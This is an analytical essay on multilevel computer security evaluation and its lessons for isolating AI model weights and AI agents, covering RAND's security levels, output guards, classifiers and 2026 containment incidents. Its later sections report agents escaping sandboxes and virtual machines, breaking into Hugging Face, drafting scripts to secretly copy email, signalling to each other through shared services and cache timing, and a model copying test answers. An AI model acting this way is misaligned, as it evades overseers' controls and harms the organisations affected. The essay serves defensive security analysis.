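The best-known casualty was a kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation developed for its VAX minicomputers. It was a virtual machine monitor, so one VAX could run several operating systems at different classification levels. To stop anyone from planting a flaw in it, the developers kept the development machine in a locked room inside a locked laboratory and did not connect it to the company's network.

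Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full testing at customers' sites did not begin until late 1989. By then the kernel ran only on computers that were slow and expensive compared with newer VAXes, and many customers had moved from shared machines to workstations. To save time, Digital had also left out Ethernet, the usual way of connecting office computers, and potential buyers criticised the omission. American export controls would probably have blocked many foreign sales, even to close NATO allies.

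Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990. Lipner, the manager responsible, says the market was too small. He knows the reasons first-hand but is also defending his own decision, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers. The field test had gone well, and the developers believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating. But it had almost 50,000 executable statements, several times the size of seL4, and they never finished its formal specification.

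Other high-security products had similar problems. Long evaluations made them expensive and out of date, so agencies bought cheaper, newer products, and low sales raised the price further. To recover the cost of a $50 million evaluation, a maker would need about $1.7 million per copy if it sold 30 copies, but $5,000 if it sold 10,000. Agencies made this worse by asking for strong security in their requests for proposals and then waiving the requirement.

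### The retreat to lighter evaluation

A 1987 government policy, with the slogan "C2 by '92", directed agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems. Lipner thinks it worked more or less by default, since most vendors put their standard operating systems through a C2 evaluation and government buyers could hardly avoid them. His table lists 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of the same product, and only 15 were at B2 or above.

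A rating could also have little to do with how people used the product. In 1996 Microsoft's Windows NT had a C2 rating that held only for a computer with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled. *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a retrospective by Schaefer, one of the *Orange Book*'s contributors, notes that the *Orange Book*'s classes were explicitly for standalone computers, while the agencies buying computers in the 1990s wanted networks.

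In a Navy experiment with military messages, a system built on the Bell-LaPadula rules was almost unusable for email between classification levels. Commercial customers did not want classification labels, so the large market that was supposed to pay for high security never appeared.

The Common Criteria replaced the *Orange Book* at the end of the 1990s, and at first its evaluators asked for just as much documentation. Then independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software, and evaluated products did no better than unevaluated ones. The American evaluators stopped certifying separation kernels in 2011. In 2014 they announced that broad evaluation of operating systems was not worth its cost, and limited themselves to testing specific features.

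The NSA runs the remaining scheme, the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). Policy requires agencies to choose commercial security products for national security systems from NIAP's list. Rolf (2023), in *Secure by Design/Secure to Market/Secure by Default*, counted 77 evaluations covering 264 configurations in fiscal year 2023. Certificates usually last two years and may be extended for a third.

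### What auditors found in 2025

The lighter scheme is faster, but an audit found serious gaps in it. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *The National Information Assurance Partnership's Evaluation and Certification Process* (2025) looked at two products from the software company Ivanti that control access to organisations' networks.

The laboratory searched public records for known flaws in October 2023 and finished its reports in December. In January 2024 Ivanti disclosed two severe flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and the NSA issued emergency directives. The laboratory searched again and did limited retesting on February 6, but Ivanti disclosed a fifth flaw two days later. NIAP certified both products on February 23.

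NIAP's policy said it would not certify a product with known security flaws. Its officials told the auditors that they had not known about the fifth flaw, and the process did not require them to look. The maker of a product also chooses the laboratory and helps choose what it tests. Ivanti sold one of the two products as a virtual private network, which gives remote users a secure tunnel into an organisation's network, but chose to have the laboratory test it against the requirements for a general network device. The certification therefore did not test the product's main feature.

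The auditors warned NIAP in May 2024, but both products were still on the list in late July 2025. NSA officials said that NIAP had no policy that let it remove a product. The auditors replied that, under a NIAP manual, the director was already supposed to withdraw a certificate when evidence showed that a product no longer met its criteria. With the usual two-year term, the certificates would have expired on their own around February 2026.

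The NSA agreed with all six of the auditors' recommendations. NIAP would search for new flaws just before certifying a product, check whether any directive banned it, and show buyers which features a laboratory had tested. The NSA also said that NIAP had removed the Ivanti products. But the DoD Office of Inspector General found that NIAP still listed newer versions, which it had certified in June 2025, and left that recommendation unresolved.

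This audit shows that a product can stay on an official list for more than a year after the NSA issues an emergency directive about it, though the audit did not cover guards.

### Time and money

The best-known cost figures for high assurance come from people with a commercial interest. Aesec's *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017) promotes the company's own security kernel, which earned an A1 rating in the 1990s. It repeats an NSA official's estimate, which the kernel maker Wind River had used in its marketing, and quotes Roger Schell, who was deputy director of the NSA's evaluation centre in 1981 and later worked for Aesec.

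| Task | Time | Cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a multilevel operating system in the 1980s, and evaluating it | 10 years or more to develop | $50–100 million to evaluate | NSA official quoted by Aesec |
| Building and evaluating a high-assurance security kernel | 10–15 years | Tens of millions of dollars | Schell, quoted by Aesec |
| Evaluating the INTEGRITY-178B separation kernel | More than 3 years | Millions of dollars | Green Hills |
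| Building a new guard | At least 2–5 years | Millions of dollars | Adam |
| Getting NetTop approved for Top Secret and Secret | More than 3 years | Not given | Meushaw and Simard |
| Certifying the Ivanti products, from the first search for flaws | Under 5 months | Not given | DoD Office of Inspector General |

The rows measure different things, but reaching high assurance takes years, while a commercial certificate can take months. A laboratory has far less work to do when it checks a short list of features.

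Reusing approvals spreads the cost. By July 2025, 35 countries had agreed to promote mutual recognition of Common Criteria certificates, though mostly at low assurance levels. American organisations can also reuse each other's test results for a guard. But reuse often stops when classified data is involved. Rolf explains that after a product passes NIAP, its maker must go through a separate process before agencies can use it in the NSA's programme for protecting classified data with two layers of commercial encryption.

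### Which explanation fits

The authorities dropped rigorous evaluation of kernels but kept rigorous testing of guards, and the NSA updates the requirements for guards every year. A good explanation of why accreditation keeps the boundaries in place should account for both decisions.

| Explanation | Dropping kernel evaluation | Keeping and tightening guards |
|---|---|---|
| The boundaries are worth their cost | Fits if evaluation did little to reduce the risk | Fits if enough attacks would come through the connection |
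| The government can demand what it wants | Fits only if the government was too small a customer for kernels | Possible, but gives no motive |
| Officials fear blame for leaks | Fits only if a certificate gave them little protection | Fits |
| Change costs too much | Fits, because few agencies had bought such systems | Explains keeping guards but not tightening the rules |

Some of the history suggests that officials weighed the costs sensibly. If evaluated products fared no better under attack than unevaluated ones, the evaluations were a poor use of money. But most of those products had C2 or B1 ratings, so their record is weak evidence about A1 kernels. Aesec quotes Schell's claim that at least six operating systems built on security kernels ran for years without a single reported security patch. That is encouraging, although these systems had few users who could have found and reported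 a flaw.

The rules for removable media are looser than those for guards, which is harder to explain as a sensible trade-off because the best-known breaches of classified networks involved discs and drives. An official could reasonably answer that a guard is a permanent connection that an attacker can probe every day and that may expose a whole network, while a disc carries one batch of files. But the 2008 worm spread across whole networks from thumb drives.

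The government had little power as a buyer of operating systems because it was a small part of the market. Companies did not redesign their products to suit it, and its own agencies bought the cheaper ones. Guards that meet NSA requirements, however, have few customers besides the government, so their makers must accept its terms or leave the business. This helps to explain why the strict rules survived for guards.

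Fear of blame also has some historical support as an explanation. When Schell was an Air Force major in the early 1970s, his commanding officer pressed him to get "expert opinion" behind the computer security programme, which led to the Anderson Panel. Its organisers recruited members from the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency partly so that its findings would seem to have the agencies' approval. A guard today needs two acceptances of risk, which also spreads responsibility. Even the looser rules for discs may fit this explanation, since an investigator would probably blame a leak on the person who carried the disc.

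If officials were acting from fear of blame, though, they should also have wanted kernel certificates, which they could point to after a leak. They might have cared less about certificates if they expected to be blamed anyway, since a kernel certificate did not cover the whole system. The Ivanti case is also hard to explain this way, because an office that feared blame would have removed the products at the first warning. But nobody at NIAP had signed for the risk to a particular system, and NIAP officials said the systems' owners were responsible for using only certified features. Fear of blame may therefore make people careful only about decisions they sign themselves, though one case is weak evidence for that.

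The level of disruption involved best explains why kernels were dropped. Few agencies depended on SCOMP, and nobody depended on the VAX kernel because Digital never sold it, so giving up such systems disrupted very little. Removing the guards and separate networks would have disrupted nearly every command. But disruption cannot explain why the NSA then raised the requirements for guards.

The size of the market and the installed systems together explain most of the pattern, but not the tightening. That could come from a real judgement about risk or from fear of blame. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, because either would lead an official to ask for another test, and only a good estimate of *d* and *s* would show whether the official had asked for too much. The uneven treatment of discs and guards slightly favours blame as the explanation. On the other hand, officials can approve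 a guard quickly in an emergency, when commanders would notice a delay.

### Proposals for reform

In the 1980s and early 1990s, European officials objected that the *Orange Book* tied a product's security features to how rigorously it was examined, so a simple device could not earn a high rating without features it did not need. The Common Criteria rate the two separately, which removed that obstacle for devices such as diodes. American defenders of the *Orange Book* replied that an ordinary programme manager could understand a single scale, and that buyers who could pick any combination would be harmed. The Ivanti case gives them some support, since a maker that could choose its requirements chose ones that did not cover the main feature.

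Aesec proposes returning to A1 kernels but reusing one kernel in many systems. Schell accepts that the first kernel would take 10 to 15 years, but says each new system built on it would then take only a couple of years. Aesec argues that a separation kernel would not save time in the same way, because each combination of programs running on it needs its own high-assurance evaluation. Supporters of MILS, who hope to reuse evaluated components, would dispute this. The American evaluators had rejected broad evaluation of operating systems in 2014, three years before Aesec's paper. Aesec would also have to overcome the weak demand that ended the VAX project.

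The European project certMILS drafted a new protection profile for separation kernels and asked interested people for comments. *Report on PP interoperability*, by Schulz, Hohenegger and colleagues, covers the 12 replies received in late 2018. Respondents generally agreed that such a profile was needed, but the largest group of them developed separation kernels and would benefit from one. They disagreed on how much examination it should require, asking for levels from EAL3 to EAL7. One respondent thought governments would be the main customers and would need a high level, while another wanted evaluators to concentrate on searching for vulnerabilities "to avoid unnecessary red tape".

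One respondent proposed a government-funded non-profit body that would run its own scheme and work internationally, which would make the judge more independent of the buyer. The project's analysts replied only that this seemed "quite ambitious".

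## Isolated networks as protection for AI model weights

AI companies now face the same question of how much a strict boundary is worth. Their most valuable secret is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the finished model.

Weights resemble the most sensitive classified material in that a company can keep them in a few places, few people need a copy, and nobody can undo a theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4, and an estimate that running a stolen model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). A thief can therefore use the model cheaply, without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered.

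Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. The timing channel that Mantel and Sudbrock described, at about 67 bits a second, would take roughly 7,600 years to leak a file of 2 terabytes. But it would leak an encryption key in seconds, and a thief who already had an encrypted copy of the weights would need only the key. RAND therefore wants protected hardware to generate the key and never release it.

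### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels according to which attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main rule for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic access control and encryption |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Storage only on servers, never on staff laptops |
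| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Staff reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying hard |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Separate storage, with hardware that limits how much data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or a tamperproof device that never releases the weights |

At level 5, RAND recommends that several people approve anything that leaves the isolated network, that nobody work on it alone, and that armed guards protect the site. It also recommends formal verification of the most critical hardware, eight layers of defence that would each hold if all the others failed, and protection equal to that of Top Secret compartmented information. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach this level.

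RAND exempts models in public use from the isolated network, because customers need to connect to them. It proposes putting those models in a tamperproof device that would run the model and return answers but have no way to output the weights, though it knew of no such device. This resembles a separation kernel with one permitted flow, except that the hardware would enforce the rule.

The limits on outgoing data are less consistent than the levels imply. At level 5, up to 50 gigabytes a month may leave the isolated network by all routes, including discs and paper, which adds up to a whole 1-terabyte model in 20 months. The suggested level 4 limit on network connections is about 5% of the weights a year, which is 12 times stricter for a model of that size. The level 4 limit still applies at level 5, so the rest would have to leave on media that people had checked. Even so, 50 gigabytes a month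 seems generous for a network whose main purpose is to keep one file in.

### How a limit on outgoing data works

Suppose a company keeps a 2-terabyte model in one building, and a thief has secretly taken control of every computer inside. All outgoing data passes through one link whose hardware can carry at most 1 megabyte a second. If the thief uses the whole link, sending the model out takes about 23 days. At 10 kilobytes a second it takes a little over 6 years, and by then the model would probably be obsolete.

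The slower link still carries about 860 megabytes a day, enough for roughly 290,000 answers of 500 words. A company's own researchers could work with that. However, the link lets out the equivalent of 16% of the weights a year, compared with 5% in RAND's example for level 4. Meeting the 5% figure would mean cutting the link to about 3 kilobytes a second.

These times assume that the thief needs the whole file, which is unlikely. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but RAND notes that versions with 4 bits per weight still perform decently. Many models also contain separate "experts" and use only a few of them for each token, and RAND warns that a quarter of the weights might be enough for dangerous capabilities. It advises companies to set limits as if the file were at least ten times smaller.

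| What the thief needs | Size | At 1 megabyte a second | At 10 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole file | 2 terabytes | 23 days | 6.3 years |
| A 4-bit copy | 500 gigabytes | 6 days | 1.6 years |
| A tenth of the file | 200 gigabytes | 2.3 days | 7.6 months |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 125 gigabytes | 1.4 days | 4.8 months |

If a thief can use a smaller copy of the weights, the company's security team has almost no time to notice the theft over the faster link, but still has months over the slower one.

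The limit also has to cover all outgoing links combined. If the company has 100 buildings with a copy in each, and each has its own 10-kilobyte link, a thief with access to all of them can send a different hundredth of the file from each and finish in 23 days. A limit enforced in software is only as secure as that software, so RAND suggests using hardware, such as a low-capacity cable. Limiting the links doesn't stop somebody from walking out with a drive, as Snowden did with memory cards, so the building also needs searches and a ban on personal devices.

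The method works only while the model is much larger than all the data the company legitimately needs to send out. RAND warns that it may fail if much smaller models become dangerous.

### What companies and outside groups have done since

Security practice in 2025 was far from level 5. A speaker in *Security*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, said developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, although he expected this to become rarer.

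Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the measures the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. They included "preliminary" limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. Anthropic did not publish the limits. It hoped eventually to lower them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before somebody noticed. It had already learned more about its data flows by building the controls. Employees needed a second person's approval each time they accessed the weights.

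Anthropic wrote that it might one day have to move its model weights to air-gapped networks. But its 2025 standard, roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3, did not aim to protect against state hackers who specifically target the company or insiders working for a state. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the company probably falls short even of this standard, because the standard covers corporate spies, including any at the cloud companies whose machines Anthropic uses. The post is an outsider's inference, not an audit, but Anthropic's use of other companies' machines is a real difference from a military network, where the owner of the secret usually controls the building too.

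The most detailed plan for level 5 comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They want companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind contributed to the work, but they and their companies do not necessarily endorse it.

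The plan has one isolated network inside another. Most researchers work on the outer network, which has no external connections. The inner network consists of "weight enclaves", which hold the most capable models and run only software that the company has tested and signed. Researchers send requests to an enclave and receive answers over a link whose capacity is limited by hardware. To save capacity, the enclave can remove the model's intermediate reasoning before sending the answer.

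Each enclave must fit in one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Larger transfers between them travel on encrypted discs or drives. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect traffic between sites on the outer network, as in the NSA's programme for classified data.

Thiergart and colleagues also want the AI chips themselves to encrypt everything that leaves them, so that a thief who controls the rest of the computer cannot read the weights. Current chips do not fully do this. Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, relies on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and chip makers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attack. *AI Security Priorities (2026)*, a research agenda published in July, lists a tamperproof device for weights among the things that still need to be developed. IFP, an American think tank, has published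 a proposal for a national programme to reach level 5, and the task force has begun building prototypes, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*.

The draft standard copies the construction rules for rooms that hold compartmented intelligence, but it makes the company's own chief security officer or site manager the accrediting authority. The Pentagon requires central approval for a guard in addition to a local official's approval. An outside approver makes sense here for the same reason, since a stolen model could harm people outside the company. An approver who shares the company's commercial deadlines may find it hard to refuse a connection. Fear of blame, which makes military officials cautious, could also have some effect on a company's approver, but the company loses money while it waits for approval.

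### Models on classified networks

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have begun to run commercial models on networks that are already isolated. Microsoft told Bloomberg in May 2024 that it had put a GPT-4 model for American intelligence agencies on a cloud with no internet connection. In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that Claude models would be available in an environment accredited for data up to Secret. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* reports that in May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks.

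This is reasonable evidence that capable models can work without the internet, but it shows much less about whether isolation protects weights from theft. The classified copy may be very well protected, but the company still has its own copies, and RAND points out that a thief needs to steal only the least secure copy.

Moving a model into an isolated network is easier than moving one out. A data diode that carries 1 gigabit a second could bring in a 2-terabyte file in about four and a half hours, or the file could be carried in on a disc. Agencies then have to check the model, which is harder because evaluators cannot read weights the way they read code.

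Updates take the same route. A company can change its public model overnight, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a model they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects troops from a sudden change or a supplier switching the model off, but improvements and security fixes also have to wait for approval. The memorandum orders faster purchasing to close the gap between the models available to the public and to national security staff, so officials evidently think classified users are behind.

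Isolation has other drawbacks for these users. The model cannot search the internet, and the company cannot easily learn from the model's mistakes because reports of them may contain secrets. If an agency trains the model further on Top Secret documents, the model may repeat them, so the new version cannot safely move down to a Secret network. This restriction will matter more because the memorandum also orders exchanges of AI models and data across several isolated networks.

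President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, according to CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The memo gives officials until October 3 to partner with "willing" companies to protect the companies' most advanced technology. The government may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, stage mock attacks and improve the security of data centres. It must also plan high-security computing sites for its own use and write baseline security practices for the agencies.

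The help with vetting could be valuable, since Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can screen its staff well enough to keep out a foreign state's agents. But the partnerships are voluntary, and the memorandum does not require companies to isolate their weights.

### Training and public service

Running a finished model for cleared users is much simpler than developing one, and critics of isolation object mainly to its effect on development. RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impossible. They were just as divided over limits on outgoing data, which some considered very useful and nearly painless, and others considered useless and very harmful to legitimate work.

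The two-part network partly addresses this, because many researchers need a model's answers but not its weights. It helps less with studying a model's internals or debugging its training, since the usual tools for that work read all the weights. Researchers doing that work would have to do it inside an enclave or use new tools.

Training is harder to do on isolated networks. It spreads one calculation over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a company may want to use chips at several sites. Ordinary training methods don't work if large amounts of data can move between sites only on drives. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a form of training in which couriers bring the results together once a day, but they call the idea speculative.

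Developers also constantly bring software and data into the isolated network. RAND expects that popular machine-learning software would fail a strict review because it depends on so many other programs, so companies would have to put great effort into securing it or write their own. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it for hidden attacks, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet detect such attacks reliably. People could check only samples, since one person would need more than 12,000 years of nonstop reading to get through 10 terabytes of text, the rumoured size of GPT-4's training data.

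If the only aim is to prevent theft, malicious imports matter less, because malware that gets into an enclave still has to send the weights out through the slow link. But it could also damage the model or plant a hidden weakness in it, which a limit on outgoing data does not prevent.

Serving a model to the public conflicts with isolation more directly. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, note that hundreds of gigabytes often pass in and out of a provider's data centres each day. A service that sends out a terabyte a day needs more than 1,000 times the capacity of the 10-kilobyte-per-second link. A thief who controls the computers running the model could hide pieces of the weights in its answers.

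They propose using separate, trusted computers to check whether the model would have produced the answers. They estimate that this would lengthen the theft of a 1-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days, though stealing a tenth of the file would take only about 20 days. They tested the method on much smaller models. Researchers are still working on such checks, most recently in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration (2026)*.

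A rival may not need the weights. NSPM-11 mentions "malicious distillation", in which an outsider asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. Neither an isolated network nor a check on the answers prevents this, because the answers are genuine. A later RAND report adds that the ideas behind a model can leak through conversations or a glimpse of a screen. A state with enough chips could use those ideas to train a similar model.

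Thiergart and colleagues design their isolated network for a company's internal use of its most capable models. They expect such models to become worth more for the company's own AI research than for answering customers, and that research needs no public connection. Isolation fits this use best, but the company would have to keep these models off the market.

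## Isolation of AI systems that could act or advise dangerously

A boundary that keeps a thief from copying a model may not keep the model from doing harm where it runs. An agent, which is a model that can operate tools, may act outside the limits its users set. A model may also give someone a dangerous answer, such as working instructions for a weapon. A boundary can block actions more easily than answers, because an action has to pass through a connection that the owner can cut. An answer does harm after someone reads it, and people have to read a model's answers for the model to be useful.

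The theory of Trojan horses applies well to the first problem. Bell and LaPadula's write rule protects secrets without anyone examining the program, which matters because nobody can yet examine a large model well enough to predict everything it will do. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so the case for isolating them is strongest before release.

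### One-way links for systems that only read

A data diode can bring news, sensor readings and software logs to a model on an isolated network, and the model cannot send anything back through it. In the reverse arrangement, which protects machinery, a model in an office can read a power plant's measurements through a diode and warn the operators, but it cannot operate the controls. In a speech reported in Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty*, the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan says he wants this for systems that many lives depend on, such as power grids and water supplies. He notes that the American nuclear regulator already requires a diode or an air gap for reactor safety systems.

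Every request for a web page sends data out. OpenAI's approach to this problem in training resembles the Naval Research Laboratory's plan to keep a copy of a low database on the high side. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes an "offline world" of saved web pages that agents can search and click through without touching live websites. A data diode carrying 10 gigabits a second could refresh a 100-terabyte copy in about 22 hours. Other controls still have to prevent a live connection, because the copy only removes the need for one.

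A diode does not inspect what it carries, so a saved page may contain instructions that someone wrote to mislead any model that reads them. The model may follow those instructions, although the author cannot collect the results. The model's answers also have to reach people, and a diode pointing inwards does not control how they do.

### Partitions for tools and passwords

Suppose an air base uses an agent to order spare parts. The agent runs in one partition, a copy of the parts catalogue is in another, and a third holds the broker, a small program that has the password for the ordering system. The separation kernel lets the agent read the catalogue and send requests to the broker, and lets only the broker reach the ordering system. The agent sends a part number and a quantity. The broker checks that the part exists, that the quantity is no more than 20 and that the day's orders come to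 less than $50,000, then adds the password and places the order.

The agent never sees the password, so it cannot use the password for anything else. It can still order 20 of the wrong part, because the broker limits the quantity but does not check whether the base needs the part. The broker is a trusted subject, and it stays small enough to verify only if the tool is narrow. If the tool can run any program, there is almost nothing the broker can usefully check.

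The same design would help with email. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports OpenAI's disclosure in November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. A broker that sends mail only to listed addresses would have blocked the copies if the scripts had run.

Partitions work less well when they share a service. In Rushby's filing clerk example, a Secret clerk spells out ENIGMA through a series of legal requests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart left messages for each other in a service they shared. During tests in the autumn, agents also found a way to communicate by timing the processor's cache, a kind of channel that seL4's proofs do not cover.

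Timing channels are a bigger concern with AI systems than on a military workstation, where a spy has to plant a program at each end of the channel. An AI company runs copies of the same model in thousands of partitions, so both ends are already in place.

### Fixed answers and free text

A guard can check an answer well when the answer has a fixed form. Suppose an isolated model looks at 1,000 satellite photographs a day and labels each one "warship", "cargo ship", "other" or "unsure". The guard passes those four labels and blocks everything else. Each label carries 2 bits, so the model can send out at most 250 bytes a day. A page of instructions, about 4 kilobytes, would take 16 days to leak this way, and someone outside would have to know how to decode it. Numbers need rounding for the same reason, since a 15-digit figure can carry about 50 bits and a three-digit figure only about 10.

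The guard cannot check whether a label is true. If the model labels a warship as a cargo ship, the guard will still pass the label, and a commander may act on it. Restricting the output to a fixed form removes dangerous instructions but not bad advice. People have to catch bad advice by checking a sample of the photographs themselves.

This approach fails for free text because a rule can check the form of a sentence but not its meaning. Dangerous instructions may contain no forbidden words, and the same paragraph may be harmless when sent to a doctor but useful to a poisoner. A guard can check the strict grammar of program code, but code that follows the grammar can still do almost anything.

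Limits on outgoing data do not help either. Stealing a 2-terabyte model over a 10-kilobyte-per-second link would take six years, but the same link would carry the page of instructions in less than half a second. Any cap low enough to stop a few kilobytes would also stop every useful answer.

Companies therefore use other models, called classifiers, to check the meaning of a model's inputs, outputs or written reasoning and to block or report what looks dangerous. Classifiers can catch a paraphrase that a word list misses, but nobody can prove that they will, and a classifier built from the model it monitors may miss the same things that model does. Classifiers resemble the human reviewer who works alongside a cross-domain guard more than the guard itself.

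### What human release would cost

An organisation could have a person read every answer before it leaves. If a public service gives a million 500-word answers a day and people read 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 33,000 hours a day, or the full working day of about 4,200 readers. Covering weekends with readers who work five days a week would take about 5,800. At an assumed $80,000 a year each, they would cost about $470 million a year, or $1.28 per answer. By the estimate of running costs that RAND cites, producing the answer costs well under a cent.

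Human reviewers would not catch dangerous answers very reliably. If one answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who reads 240 a day would see one about every 42 working days, and may well have stopped looking for them by then. Most reviewers would also fail to recognise dangerous chemistry, and those who could would learn it from the answer.

Having people review answers before release makes more sense for a small group of users. A laboratory whose scientists get 1,000 answers a day from a model with dangerous knowledge needs four or five expert readers, and it can screen both the scientists and the readers as governments screen people for clearances. Guards between two classified networks work under similar conditions, with few messages and identified senders.

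### The 2026 incidents

Agents crossed their limits several times in 2026, and the companies' own reports describe most of the cases.

- In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test got past the controls that were meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, so the boundary existed and the agents defeated it (OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account).
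- Claude models gained access to three real organisations' systems during tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), because a testing partner had misconfigured the boundary and left the internet open.
- In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet, where the boundary was absent because the testers had deliberately allowed access.
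- On September 20, an OpenAI research model reached the internet through a misconfigured boundary, and the company paused training of its most capable models until October 1, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026) also reports that a Meta model got into another firm's systems after a testing error like the one at Anthropic's partner, and that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI got around its restrictions to copy test answers.

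Misconfiguration was the most common cause in this short list, and all these machines had some physical path to the internet. Vaughan points out that the July boundary was a software setting on shared cloud computers, not an air gap. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how well an air gap would hold, but better evidence that software boundaries fail through ordinary mistakes, as the Pentagon's did in 2008 after administrators had left autorun on.

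The companies were slow to notice. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face, and one of its teams had seen early signs in late May. Anthropic's earliest case dates from April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of Democratic Rep. Casar. Anthropic began searching its records only after OpenAI disclosed the July breach.

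The incidents were also rare. InfoCom reports that Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, a rate of about one in 47,000. At that rate, a trial of 500 runs would have about a 1% chance of showing the problem. The rate inside the misconfigured environment must have been higher, since most of the runs took place elsewhere, but the figure shows why an inspector can learn so little from a short test.

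The models in the July tests and in both Anthropic cases ran without their usual safeguards because the testers wanted to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. That is a reason to treat testing as more dangerous than ordinary use.

### What the laboratories changed

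Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. By default, its cybersecurity tests now run in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment with no internet access. The only permitted connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection are kept outside the sandbox. Before a test, testers should have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also check that the task can be solved, because agents that cannot solve a task tend to look for other routes. A classifier monitors each run and can block actions before they happen. Anthropic requires the same practices of outside organisations that test its unreleased models. The New Indian Express' *OpenAI to train AI models without internet access* reports that Anthropic has also begun restricting internet access for its newest models.

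OpenAI went further with training, removing live internet access for all its frontier models. It now also monitors the written reasoning of its more capable models whenever they train or take tests with tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

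During the September pause, OpenAI also had its own agents attack the new boundaries. According to the company's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from OpenAI's monitors. They did escape from virtual machines, and they found a previously unknown flaw in Brotli, a common data-compression program. OpenAI fixed what they found. The company did not claim that no route exists, and Rushby's warning about such tests still applies.

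The escapes matter for the choice between large hosts and small kernels. Ordinary virtual machines resemble NetTop more than seL4, so an agent that is good at finding flaws has far more code to search. A verified kernel would remove many of those flaws, but not the timing channels, and it would be hard to adapt to the accelerator chips that train models.

### The argument over full isolation

An open letter with 499 signatures, including those of the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked in October for an air gap as the starting point for any model that can carry out cyberattacks. According to InfoCom, the signatories also want an international body to set containment standards and want companies to record and publish failures. They ask for more research on making models behave predictably, but do not want isolation to wait for it. Vaughan argues that making models trustworthy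 is a research problem with no deadline, whereas engineers already know how to limit what a machine can reach.

People who have worked at AI companies object that isolation would be expensive and difficult. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026) cites Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who said that cutting data centres off from the internet would mean placing research teams inside them. He doubted that the gain would justify this if only one company did it. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer added that thousands of researchers constantly build and change training environments, which makes sandboxing a model much harder than outsiders suppose. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" from the new security measures.

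In October, OpenAI nevertheless said that frontier training should have no internet access, which weakens the claim that training requires it. The company did not go as far as Adler described, since its researchers do not have to move into the data centres. People still disagree about whether software controls are enough or the physical connection should be removed too. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether models that learn to browse in a saved copy of the web will be as capable on the real one.

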